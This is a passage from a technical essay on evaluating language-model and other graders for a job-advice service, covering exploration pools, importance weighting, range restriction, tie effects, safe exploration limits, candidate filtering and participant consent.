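A simple average over the explored cases would put G ahead by about 0.9 points. Weighting the large reversals by 2 and the other cases by 20 gives an expected difference of −0.06 points, practically a tie. The service may still want to use G for the people in the first row.

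Reweighting makes estimates less precise because frequent large weights raise the variance, as *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) explains. In the example, the weights for exploring give an effective sample size of about 5,100 out of 5,900. If the service explored the last two rows at 0.5% instead of 5%, their weights would be 200, and the effective sample size would be about 510 out of 1,490.

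Letting the graders' own scores completely determine the probabilities is also risky. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) derives the best sampling probabilities for evaluating a classifier with few labels, but these probabilities depend on the unknown true answers. Substituting the classifier's predictions led to overconfidence, so the paper uses a different estimate. Giving each case a minimum chance of being explored protects an advice service from the same mistake.

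Some of the candidates also need to be chosen at random, because reweighting can't correct for drafts that never enter the pool. The randomly chosen draft gives each uncontested draft some chance of entering. It also helps test a grader built later, which may disagree with G and H about people and drafts that selecting on disagreement between G and H would never have included.

### Errors that all graders share

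Selecting on disagreement can't find a mistake that every grader makes. If all of them rank the short draft about phoning the foreman near the bottom, they agree on its order relative to higher-ranked drafts, so the rule never selects it. Each grader's error can be thought of as a part common to all graders plus a part of its own, and the common part cancels when the service subtracts one grader's scores from another's. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte acknowledge the equivalent problem for images, where both models may make the same mistake on a misleading picture, which then causes no controversy.

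MINDACT has this gap too. The trial assigned chemotherapy to every woman whom both measures placed at high risk, so it can't show whether some of them would have done as well without it. It also can't show whether chemotherapy would have helped any of the women whom both measures placed at low risk.

Adding a grader that judges differently can turn some shared errors into disagreements, even if it is a poor grader overall. In the sentence study, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues altered natural sentences so that one model rated them at least as probable as before while another rated them less probable. People usually preferred the original, even when one of the strongest models had rated the altered version at least as probable. Pairing a strong model with a relatively weak one was enough to expose such errors. An advice service could similarly add a simple grader trained on past interviews,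 or a few rules written by a job counsellor. Most disagreements between that grader and the others would probably come from its own mistakes, so testing them would use up many explored cases. When the added grader shares the others' error, the service has to rely on the randomly chosen draft or on deliberately varied advice.

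## How the quality range of a pool changes a grader's score

Choosing cases on which graders disagree pushes their measured accuracy toward 50%. The quality of the candidates can also raise or lower it substantially. In the four-candidate example, adding one weak piece of advice raised both graders' measured accuracy. The same grader can therefore seem strong in one pool and weak in another.

This makes published figures hard to compare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists 13 studies that correlated a language-model judge's scores with those of human experts. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The judges and tasks differed, but a single judge could in principle produce that whole range if some studies used answers of similar quality and others mixed very good answers with very bad ones.

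### Range restriction

Range restriction is the fall in a measured correlation when the items compared cover only a narrow band of scores. Psychologists know it from selection tests, such as a medical school's entrance exam. The school sees later results only for the students it admits, who all did well in the exam. Their exam scores differ little, so the scores predict their later results poorly, even if the exam separated them well from weaker applicants. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it orders the people it selected.

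Let r be the correlation between scores and outcomes over the full range of advice. Let u be the standard deviation of the scores in the pool divided by their standard deviation over the full range. The correlation in the pool is then

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

To see why, suppose the outcome is a straight-line function of the score plus noise, and its variance over the full range is 1. The line accounts for r² of that variance and the noise for 1 − r². Narrowing the range of scores multiplies the line's part by u² but doesn't change the noise, so the variance in the pool is 1 − r² + r²u². The new correlation is the square root of the line's share of this variance. The same formula applies to a pool wider than the reference range, where u is above 1.

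| Spread of scores relative to the full range (u) | Correlation in the pool, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.87 |

By this formula, a judge's correlation of 0.69, the median in healthcare, would drop to 0.40 if the scores had slightly less than half the spread and rise to 0.94 if they had nearly three times the spread.

Pools of top picks restrict the range severely. In the simple model of selection from 16 drafts, the grader's scores correlate at 0.71 with true quality across all drafts. Among the top picks alone, one from each person's drafts, the spread of scores is about 54% as large and the correlation falls to 0.48. The grader is still just as good at choosing from 16 drafts, so judging it by how well it orders its own top picks would repeat Burt's fallacy.

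The quality range has lowered agreement in some real comparisons and raised it in others. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) found almost no correlation between GPT-4o's marking and human marking of several models' answers to Japanese exam questions. It attributes this partly to a narrow range, since human markers put accuracy near 25%, and partly to having only four questions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had human raters assess 300 samples of models' behaviour, drawn equally from those that language-model judges had scored low, middling and high. It warns that the wider range improves the agreement between judges and people, and that the figures apply only to that subset.

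### When correcting back is unsafe

Solving the formula for r gives a correction known after the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

$$r=\frac{r'/u}{\sqrt{1+r'^2\left(1/u^2-1\right)}}$$

The correction brings a correlation of 0.28, measured in a pool with half the full spread, back to 0.5. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* that this version assumes a straight-line relationship, the same amount of noise at every score, and selection on the score itself. They cite evidence that corrected figures are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail somewhat.

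An advice service has reasons to be more cautious. The relationship between score and true quality may not be a straight line, because overoptimization can make true quality fall as scores rise. Selection may also depend on more than one grader's scores, as when a pool contains G's pick, H's pick and the deployed advice. For such cases, *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* recommends correcting for all the selection variables together, which requires knowing how they vary and correlate in the full population.

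In simulations by Pfaffel and colleagues, Thorndike's formulas were less accurate than multiple imputation for yes-or-no outcomes, such as getting an interview. Multiple imputation fills in the missing outcomes many times from a fitted model and averages the results. But it also assumes that the pattern among the observed cases holds for the missing ones.

It is also unclear what the full range of advice would be. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that a legitimate correction needs accurate variances for both the sample and the right reference population. That population is everyone who applied in the case of an exam, but for generated advice it depends on the model and its instructions, and anyone can widen it by asking for worse drafts. Correcting to a range that includes advice the service would never consider makes a grader look better than it would be on the advice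 it will actually grade.

Correction also magnifies sampling error. Suppose a service measures a correlation of 0.14 on 450 people in a pool with a quarter of the full spread. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.23 before correction and from about 0.20 to 0.69 after it.

A service that puts a randomly chosen draft in every pool doesn't need the correction. These random drafts cover the generator's full quality range, so the service can measure the relationship directly among the people who received them.

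### Between contexts and within them

A wide range of contexts can inflate a correlation just as a wide range of advice can. In the invented example below, two graders predict interview rates for the same three pieces of advice, given to a nurse in a city short of nurses and to the warehouse worker.

| Person | Advice | True interview rate | Grader K | Grader L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Phone former employers | 52% | 48% | 22% |
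| Nurse | Tailor each application | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Nurse | Apply in related occupations | 48% | 52% | 18% |
| Warehouse worker | Phone former employers | 22% | 18% | 22% |
| Warehouse worker | Tailor each application | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Warehouse worker | Apply in related occupations | 18% | 22% | 18% |

Over all six rows, K's scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the true rates, and L's have a correlation of 0.11. But K picks the worst advice for both people, while L picks the best. K's overall correlation is high only because its scores reflect that nurses find interviews easily. The within-context correlation, calculated after subtracting each person's average from the scores and the rates, is −1 for K and +1 for L.

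The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two kinds of agreement:

$$r=r_B\sqrt{b_S\,b_O}+r_W\sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_O)}$$

Here r_B is the correlation between the contexts' average scores and average outcomes, and r_W is the within-context correlation. The share of variance that lies between contexts is b_S for the scores and b_O for the outcomes. In the example, almost 99% of the variance in the true rates and in K's scores lies between contexts, so K's r_W of −1 lowers its overall correlation by only about 0.01. L's scores average 20% for both people, so its b_S is zero, and its overall correlation of 0.11 comes entirely from r_W.

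The formula helps to interpret the best-of-four study by Landesberg, in which one judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall and 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so within-prompt agreement contributed only 0.06 of the 0.47. The overall correlation would still have been 0.41 if the judge had been unable to compare answers to the same prompt, and only 0.63 if its scores had perfectly tracked the differences between those answers.

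### Ties and lost gains

Landesberg's 5,000 prompts each had four ordinary responses. Two came from the same Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The main measure was recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's picks achieve:

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{\text{judge's picks}-\text{random picks}}{\text{best picks}-\text{random picks}}$$

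If scores and quality are normally distributed and never tie, recovery equals the within-context correlation. In the simple model, the top pick of 16 drafts had a quality of 1.25 and the best draft 1.77, so recovery and the correlation were both 0.71. The judge in the study recovered 21.0%, less than the 27% expected from its within-prompt correlation of 0.27.

Ties probably explain much of the shortfall, because the judge gave both responses the same score in about 67% of pairs. Among the remaining pairs, excluding those whose reference scores tied, it ordered 67.6% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 55.2% when each of its ties counted as half right.

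Asking the judge to compare two responses directly can reveal preferences that don't show in its scores. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Of those pairs, 500 contained a deliberately bad answer, which made both recovery figures higher. Comparing all six pairs did not help judges choose among four responses. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini's recovery fell from 26.2% with ordinary scores to 12.3% with these comparisons.

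Finer scales don't necessarily help either, because breaking a tie improves a grader's picks only if the better response comes out ahead. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that gave each response true-or-false verdicts with judges that gave ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings, but were not consistently more accurate when measured against a majority vote of three stronger models.

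### Where the reference scores came from

Landesberg takes the reference scores from an earlier data release without describing how they were made, and calls them proxies for true quality. The scores probably come from the study by Landesberg and Narayan, which appears to have used the same prompts and five kinds of response. In that study, GPT-5 supplied the reference scores.

The later paper names the same version of GPT-5 as its judge and does not explain the overlap. It also reports using a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, but according to the earlier paper, this setting was unavailable for GPT-5. In the later paper's pilot on 40 prompts, GPT-5's ordinary scores recovered 79.8% of the possible gain, far above the main result. The judge in the main study may therefore have been a different model, such as GPT-4.1 nano, the cheap judge in the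 earlier study.

If the labels are GPT-5's, the 21.0% measures how well one model's scores reproduce another's. In any case, they are not real outcomes.

The same caution applies to the study's comparison of five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
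| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge's overall correlation is higher than its within-prompt correlation. Recovery mostly rises with within-prompt correlation, though Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini are in the opposite order, perhaps by chance. GPT-5.2 may lead partly because it is similar to GPT-5, if GPT-5 wrote the labels.

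Rescaling the judges' scores to fit the reference scores, without reversing the order of any two responses, raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but hardly changed recovery. A developer could report the higher correlation as an improvement in the grader, although people would receive nearly the same advice as before.

### Adding plainly bad answers

The data also contain a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt. Including it changes every measure, although the judge is the same.

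| Measure | Four ordinary answers | With the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Pairs in the right order, leaving out ties | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

The judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs that included a bad answer. The combined figure of 88.2% implies that these pairs made up about two thirds of those counted, although they are only 4 of the 10 possible pairs among five answers. Most of the other pairs were left out as ties, which gave the easy pairs with a bad answer even more influence on the combined figure.

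Recovery rises because a bad candidate lowers the average result of random choice. Suppose three sensible pieces of advice lead to interviews for 24%, 22% and 20% of people, and a grader can't tell them apart. Its picks average 22%, the same as random choice, so its recovery is zero. The service then adds advice to wait for employers to call, which leads to interviews for only 6%. Random choice now averages 18%. The grader avoids the new advice but still chooses blindly among the other three, so its picks still average 22% and people are no better off. But its recovery is now 67%, because its picks beat random choice by 4 points and the best advice beats it by 6.

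Bad candidates are still worth including, because a grader may fail to recognize them. Landesberg and Narayan fitted their conversion of the cheap judge's scores to ordinary answers. It predicted the averages for three other sources of ordinary answers without a significant error, but overrated deliberately bad answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test without bad answers would have missed this. Such errors matter most to a service whose grader chooses among many drafts.

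Plainly bad advice is a weak test, however, because nearly every grader will pass. A more informative test uses advice that reads well but that experienced counsellors expect to fail, such as a polished plan for sending the same CV to 200 firms. A grader can score this advice even if the service isn't allowed to give it to anyone, but without outcomes the test compares the grader only with the counsellors' opinion.

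The two uses of weak candidates conflict only if the service combines all the results in one number, so it should report each type of pair separately, as in this invented example.

| Type of pair | Share of pairs | Advantage of the higher-scored advice |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensible actions | 45% | 1 point |
| Two wordings of one action | 15% | 0 points |
| Sensible advice and weak advice | 40% | 9 points |

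If the deployed advice is always sensible, the first row is a better guide to how much the grader could improve the service than the average over all pairs. The gain in that row is much smaller than the average, which is about 4 points. The last row shows that the grader is probably safe to use with a generator that sometimes writes weak advice.

### What to report with a pool

Anyone reporting a grader's score should first state how many candidates the pool had, where each came from, and how many were deliberately weak. They should then give the spread of each grader's scores, both within a typical pool and across all pools. Some graders use only a small part of their scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that judges built on two Qwen3 models gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems close to 10 out of 10, while judges built on GPT-OSS models used much more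 of the range.

The service should also report how many pairs tie, how many pools have a tie for first place, and how many pools have the same score for every candidate. These counts can differ a great deal. If a grader gives six candidates 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, but the grader still ranks some candidates above others. If it gives every candidate in a pool the same score, the outcomes can't be used to test its choices.

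Within-context agreement is harder to measure than in a study with reference scores, because the service sees only one outcome per person. It can use the fact that the draw was random. Let Sᵢ be the score of the advice that person i received, S̄ᵢ the average score in her pool, and vᵢ the variance of the scores in that pool, with the average and the variance weighted by the serving probabilities. Let ȳ be the overall interview rate. The service can then estimate

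$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum_i(S_i-\bar S_i)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i v_i}$$

This is how much the interview rate changes per unit of score when comparing candidates for the same person. Easy contexts cannot inflate it, because a person's situation doesn't affect whether she draws a high-scoring or low-scoring candidate from her pool. In the nurse and warehouse worker example, its expected value is −1 for K and +1 for L.

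A slope is more useful here than a correlation. With an interview rate of 20%, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If the true rates of a person's drafts have a standard deviation of 2 points, even a perfect grader's scores would have a within-context correlation of only 0.05 with interviews. Under the straight-line assumption, narrowing the range of scores leaves the slope unchanged but makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the grader's errors also have a standard deviation of 2 points, so the true slope is 0.5. With 8,000 explored cases and four randomly chosen drafts in each pool, the standard error is about 0.18. Halving the spread of the scores would raise the standard error to about 0.37, and the service would need four times as many people for the same precision.

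The last figure is the gain from the grader's top pick. A service can't calculate recovery, because it never learns which candidate would have been best for each person. It can compare the top pick with the random draft and with the deployed advice. Weak drafts raise the gain over the random draft by lowering that draft's average, but they don't change the gain over the deployed advice unless the grader picks them.

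## Choosing the pool's size, shares and exclusions

A service could justify putting a dozen kinds of advice in its pool, including each grader's top pick, a random draft, unfamiliar actions and edited versions of the deployed advice. Each addition makes new claims testable but leaves fewer people for the other candidates. The table below assumes that the service can explore 8,000 cases, that about 20% of people get an interview, and that the service draws evenly from the pool. A candidate here means a role, such as "G's top pick", because the text changes from person to person. The last column is calculated with Lehr's rule.

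| Candidates | Possible comparisons | People per candidate | Smallest difference a comparison can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,000 | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 3 | 2,667 | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 6 | 2,000 | 3.6 points |
| 8 | 28 | 1,000 | 5.1 points |
| 16 | 120 | 500 | 7.2 points |

Going from two candidates to eight allows 28 comparisons instead of one, but doubles the smallest difference each comparison can detect. If the real differences are 2 to 4 points, most of the 28 comparisons will be inconclusive, and one or two may look significant by chance.

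Comparisons with the deployed advice can use the ordinary cases, so with four candidates they can detect a difference of about 2.5 points instead of 3.6.

### When a rare candidate is worth including

Leaving advice out of the pool biases the estimated value of any policy that would choose it, but including it with a low probability of being served adds variance. Douglas and colleagues derive a condition under which including it is sure to reduce the total error.

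Let π be the probability that the policy under test would give advice a in context x, p the serving probability of a, μ its interview rate, and Pr(x) the share of cases with that context. Leaving a out adds at least (Pr(x)πμ)² to the squared bias. Including it adds at most

$$\frac{\Pr(x)}{N}\,\pi^2\left(\frac{\mu}{p}-\mu^2\right)$$

to the variance over N explored cases. The first quantity is larger than the second whenever

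$$p>\frac{1}{\mu\,\big(N\Pr(x)+1\big)}$$

With an interview rate of 20% and 999 explored cases in the context, the threshold is 0.5%. About five of the 999 people would receive the advice, and about one of them would get an interview. In general, at the threshold, we should expect roughly one success with that advice in that context.

This is a low threshold. An interview rate measured on five people has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so the service would learn almost nothing about the advice. The condition guarantees only that a noisy estimate is better than counting the advice as certain to fail. It is also sufficient but not necessary, so a candidate below the threshold may still be worth including. The proof also holds the other candidates' probabilities fixed, but in a real pool, any share given to one candidate comes from the others.

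The condition is less useful when every context is unique. With one case per context, the threshold at a 20% interview rate would be 250%, which no candidate can meet. This alone isn't a reason for the service to drop the advice, because the proof includes only the bias from one context, and the biases add up if the service leaves the advice out for everyone. Treating all 8,000 people as one context gives a threshold of about 0.06%. For a service with a handful of candidates, the table above is a much more demanding guide than either figure.

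### Sharing the cases among several graders

For a single grader, the most precise estimate comes from serving that grader's own picks. With several graders, the service has to compromise. Douglas and colleagues find the probabilities that minimize the average error over a set of policies:

$$p(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[\pi(a\mid x)^2\big]\;\mu(x,a)}$$

The expectation is over the policies the service might test, weighted by how much it cares about each. If every policy serves one top pick, the expectation is the share w of graders that pick a, so the serving probability is proportional to the square root of wμ. This is because the average variance contains a term wμ/p for each candidate, and moving a little probability from one candidate to another stops reducing the variance when wμ/p² is equal for both.

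Suppose two of three graders recommend phoning former employers and one recommends tailoring each application. If both lead to interviews equally often, the rule gives phoning a share of about 59% and tailoring about 41%. An even split would give 50% each, and a split in proportion to the number of graders recommending each would give 67% and 33%.

Here, the square-root rule makes the main term in the average variance only 3% lower than either of the other splits does. If nine of ten graders picked e, the rule would give e 75% and h 25%, and that term would be 20% lower. Differences in interview rates matter even less. Two candidates with equal numbers of graders behind them and rates of 24% and 20% would get shares of about 52% and 48%. Adjusting the shares for predicted rates is hardly worthwhile, particularly since Douglas and colleagues find that using noisy predictions directly can increase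 the error.

The rule gives no share to a candidate that no policy in the set would choose, so lower-ranked candidates go untested. To test them, a service has to add policies that choose them, such as "give a random draft", and decide how much those estimates matter.

### Narrow, soft and uniform pools

Douglas and colleagues prove that an even draw over every option minimizes the worst possible error when the service knows neither which policies it will test nor how well any advice works. Their simulations show that this approach can be inefficient when there are many options.

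In one simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, the policy under test chose evenly among the ten best. A narrow logging policy drew evenly from the ten with the highest predicted success, and a uniform one drew from all 10,000. A thousand observations from the narrow policy gave about the same accuracy as 100,000 from the uniform one. In a thousand uniform draws, only about one is among the ten best recommendations, and it has a weight of 1,000. The success rate estimated from those thousand draws is therefore usually 0% and occasionally 100%, although the true rate is under 10%. The narrow policy's advantage depends on predictions good enough to identify most of the ten best.

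The earlier simulation, in which a pool of 181 options did best for testing a policy that chose among 200, also included soft policies. These favour options with high predicted success but leave every option some chance. In the softmax version, an option's probability of being chosen rises exponentially with its predicted success, while in the power version that probability is proportional to the predicted success raised to a power. The table shows the mean squared error at each method's best setting.

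| Logging policy | 1,000 observations | 100,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.000039 | 0.000000052 |
| Soft (power) | 0.000050 | 0.000000052 |
| Soft (softmax) | 0.0019 | 0.0000025 |

The best narrow pool grew from 181 options to 249 with the larger sample, because more data reduces variance but not bias. The paper's main text and appendix give different numbers of available options for these runs, so the two columns may not be strictly comparable. Choosing the best settings also required the true error, which a real service never knows.

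Douglas and colleagues suggest starting with a pool about as large as the number of options the tested policy uses. For two graders that each choose one draft, that means at most two candidates, and any additional candidates should be included to test some other claim.

### Adding to an existing log

A service that already has explored cases should choose its new ones to fill the gaps. Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, work out how. They weight every case, old or new, by the average serving probability over both periods:

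$$\bar p(a\mid x)=\frac{n_{\text{old}}\,p_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)+n_{\text{new}}\,p_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose a service gave e in 60% of 6,000 old cases, the deployed advice d in 30%, and h in 10%. It can now explore 3,000 more cases, and all three matter equally. Since 3,600 people have already received e, the service should give e to nobody, d to 900 people and h to 2,100. That brings d and h to 2,700 people each.

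Averaging the probabilities also matters. If each person who received h kept the weight from their own period, the 600 old cases would each have a weight of 10 and the 2,100 new ones about 1.4, so the effective sample size for h would be only about 1,260. With the averaged probability, all 2,700 people have the same weight of 3.3.

Tucker and Joachims tested the method on news recommendations from Yahoo's front page, with a pool of 19 articles. They started with 900 logged cases and added 100. Their choice of new cases gave a more precise estimate than serving the tested policy's own recommendations or drawing articles evenly, across a broad range of settings. But they prove that for a policy that always makes the same choice, the best new cases are the policy's own choices, so a service testing one grader gains nothing from their method beyond the averaged weights.

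With several policies, they limit the variance of the worst-estimated policy instead of the average variance. When two graders pick e and one picks h, this gives e and h equal shares, because only h provides data on the third grader. A service that must not misjudge any grader may prefer equal shares to the 59–41 split.

The method assumes that people and outcomes are the same in both periods. Since the job market may have changed, some new cases should still go to e. With generated drafts, the service must also build its pools the same way in both periods, or the unknown probabilities of producing each pool will no longer cancel.

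The log can also include ordinary cases, where the service gave the deployed advice with probability 1. If the service builds and saves pools for these cases, without serving advice from them, it can use the cases to evaluate a policy that sometimes chooses the deployed advice. This takes only computing time and frees most of the deployed advice's share in the pool for alternatives.

### Buying cases from several sources

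Sometimes a service can't set the probabilities itself. For example, it might collect cases through its own website, a charity and a telephone line, each of which already randomizes advice differently and charges its own price per case. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, study how to spend a fixed budget across such sources. Their algorithm repeatedly buys a case from the source that gives the largest reduction, per unit of cost, in the error of the worst-estimated policy, and updates its estimates as outcomes arrive.

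A source that costs more per case can be better value. If the website serves h in 10% of cases at £1 each, and the telephone line serves it in 50% at £3 each, then £300 spent on the website yields 30 people who receive h, while the same amount spent on the telephone line yields 50. Once enough people have received h, another source may become better value.

In their simulations with five sources and four policies, the best plan changed with the prices. It didn't use the source with the most even coverage when that source cost 16 times as much as the cheapest. When it cost twice as much, and some other prices had changed too, the source supplied 74% of the cases. With the largest budget, the algorithm's worst error was within about 2% of the worst error of a plan made with full knowledge of the reward distribution. It was 42% to 51% lower than the worst error from always buying from the cheapest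 source.

Biswas and Zhu also simulated outcomes for 2,139 participants in an HIV drug trial. The best plan took 81% of its cases from the cheapest source and the rest from two others that covered treatments that were rare in the first. With a budget of 12,000, the algorithm's worst error was 11% to 18% lower than that of three simpler rules.

Two of their assumptions would cause trouble for an advice service. They assume that all sources draw on the same population and have the same success rates, but people who telephone probably differ from people who use a website. Their simulations also refit the algorithm's estimates every ten cases, but interview results take 30 days, so a job service would have to buy in monthly batches.

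### Keeping average results near the deployed advisor's

The usual way to limit losses from exploration is to follow the existing advisor most of the time and otherwise pick at random, giving every option an equal chance. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021), which extends their paper *Safe Optimal Design*, shows that this method can waste some of the exploration that a safety limit allows.

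The paper's limit requires the average result to be at least some fraction of the existing advisor's, say 80%, whatever the true success rates are. If nothing is known about those rates, any one option might be the only one that works, so each option must keep at least 80% of its current probability. This leaves 20% of the total probability to reassign. The paper's method, called water-filling, gives it to the options with the lowest probabilities until they are level.

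| Design | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing advisor | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Existing advisor 80% of the time, even draw 20% | 14.7% | 30.7% | 54.7% |
| Existing advisor 55% of the time, even draw 45% | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% |
| Water-filling | 26% | 26% | 48% |

The third row is the most exploratory mix that meets the limit, because option 3 can't fall below 48%. Water-filling meets the same limit but serves the rarest option 26% of the time instead of 20.5%. The even draw is wasteful because it gives part of the free probability to options that people already receive often.

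Zhu and Kveton also show that the best mix is optimal when the existing advisor uses at most two different probabilities. An advisor that always gives one answer uses only 1 and 0, so water-filling does not improve on the best mix. The usual recipe, which draws evenly from the whole pool, can still do worse than that mix. Suppose the pool holds the deployed advice and three alternatives, and the service explores 5% of cases. An even draw over all four gives each alternative 1.25% of all cases. Leaving the deployed advice out of the draw gives each 1.67%, a third more, and still serves the deployed advice 95% of the time.

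*Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) adapts the idea to comparing a new policy with the existing one. In its example, the existing policy serves three options 40%, 10% and 50% of the time, and the new one serves them 10%, 40% and 50% of the time. The third option can't affect the difference between the policies, so without a safety limit the best design splits all cases evenly between the first two.

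Suppose the limit is again 80%. The three options must keep at least 32%, 8% and 40%, and the remaining 20% should all go to the second, making the shares 32%, 28% and 40%. Following the existing policy 80% of the time and the new one 20% would serve the second option only 16% of the time. By the variance measure that Wan and colleagues use, the safe design needs about 27% fewer cases than this mix. In their simulations, such designs were also more accurate than both the mix and Zhu and Kveton's design, whose exploration does not depend on the policies being compared.

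### Why a safe average doesn't protect each person

Once a service has outcome data, it no longer has to guard against every possible set of success rates. Wan and colleagues note that a design can then break the limit in some contexts and make up for it in others. For example, warehouse workers may do worse while nurses do better, and the average still stays within the limit.

A limit on the average can miss serious harm even without such trade-offs. Suppose that, among 160,000 cases, 2,000 people are advised to turn down temporary work and wait for a better job, and that this cuts their interview rate from 20% to 10%. They get 200 fewer interviews, but the overall rate falls only from 20% to about 19.9%. A rule that requires at least 95% of the deployed advisor's result would allow a rate as low as 19%. Some of the 2,000 might also fall behind on their rent, which the interview rate doesn't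 measure.

A 1% serving probability makes it unlikely that a particular person will receive harmful advice, but it doesn't reduce the harm to anyone who does. Before the draw, the service therefore needs to check every candidate for harm to the person who might receive it, in addition to any limit on the average. It should also monitor outcomes by type of advice and group of people during the run, and decide in advance what result would make it withdraw a candidate.

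### Excluding candidates

A safety filter determines which candidates may enter the pool. If the filter is one of the graders under test, it also determines what we can learn about that grader from the test. In the earlier example with four pieces of advice, if G removed its two lowest-ranked candidates, H's top-ranked candidate would be missing and G would win by 4 points instead of 2.

Using the grader as a filter also hides its mistakes. If it scores good advice too low, nobody receives that advice, so no outcome can show that the score was wrong. A separate filter trained on the same ratings may make the same mistakes, and could remove the two-sentence draft about phoning the foreman merely because it looks careless. It's safer to exclude only advice that risks specific harms, such as contact with an abusive former employer or loss of benefits, and to judge quality by the outcomes.

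The service should save every excluded candidate with the reason for its exclusion and all the graders' scores. It can then count how often the filter removed each grader's first choice. Suppose the filter removed G's first choice in 2% of cases and H's in 9%. If the live system will use the same filter, the test still compares what people would receive under each grader. But nobody received H's first choice in those 9% of cases, so without further assumptions H's value under a looser filter could lie anywhere in a range 9 points wide.

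Counsellors could review a random sample of the excluded drafts and correct the filter if it removes sound advice, so that later pools include similar drafts. Their review would not provide outcome data for the drafts already excluded, so claims about that advice would remain untested until somebody receives it.

Exclusions can also depend on the person. Advice to phone former employers may be fine for most people but not for someone who left after a harassment complaint. The estimate for that advice then applies only to people who were eligible to receive it.

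### Consent and review

Tucker and Joachims note that the original paper on their Yahoo data, which came from randomized article recommendations, did not say that users had opted in. They thought harm unlikely because human editors had chosen the articles and the data revealed no personal information. The first reason applies to an advice service only if someone has approved the candidate advice to a similar standard, and bad job advice can do far more harm than a dull article.

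Other studies gave people more choice. In the French trial, for example, job seekers could decline to see their recommendation. The Common Rule, the US federal rules on research with human participants, lets an ethics board waive consent if the study meets certain conditions, including that it poses minimal risk and that researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver. These rules may not apply to a private company that receives no federal research funding, but its users face the same risks.

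A reasonable approach for a job service is to tell people that it sometimes tests different advice, explain what it records, and let them opt out without losing access. It should ask before choosing the explored cases, so that people who opt out receive the deployed advice and the random draw among the rest remains valid. The results then describe only those who agreed. If someone withdraws after seeing her advice, dropping her from the analysis could bias the comparison, because people may be more likely to leave after unpromising advice. The service should explain beforehand how it will handle such withdrawals.

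Independent reviewers can't read every generated draft in advance, but they can approve the types of advice, the filter, the groups to exclude from exploration and the stopping rules. For people in urgent need, such as those about to lose their homes, the safest rule may be not to explore.

### A mixed pool for the job-advice service

Suppose the service explores 8,000 of its 160,000 cases, chosen at random after excluding people who have opted out. It mainly wants to decide whether to adopt G, H or neither. For each explored case, a language model writes 16 drafts, including at least one that recommends phoning former employers. The filter removes unsafe drafts, both graders score the rest, and the service assembles this pool.

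| Candidate | Purpose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| G's top pick from the drafts | Test G against the deployed advice and against H | 30% |
| H's top pick from the drafts | Test H in the same way | 30% |
| A draft chosen at random | Separate each grader's contribution from the generator's, and sample the lower ranks | 20% |
| A draft about phoning former employers | Find out whether both graders undervalue this action | 10% |
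| The deployed advice | Check that explored cases otherwise run like ordinary ones | 10% |

If one text fills several roles, its shares add up. For example, when G and H pick the same text, it has a 60% chance. If a person has no former employers, or the filter rules out phoning them, that 10% goes to the random draft.

Suppose the graders pick the same draft for half of the people. With interview rates near 20%, the test can then reliably detect the following differences:

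- about 2 points between G's picks and the deployed advice, using the ordinary cases for comparison
- about 4.6 points between G's and H's picks where they differ, or 2.3 points in the overall value of the two policies
- about 3.5 points between G's picks and random drafts
- about 4 points between phoning former employers and the deployed advice, if nearly everyone is eligible

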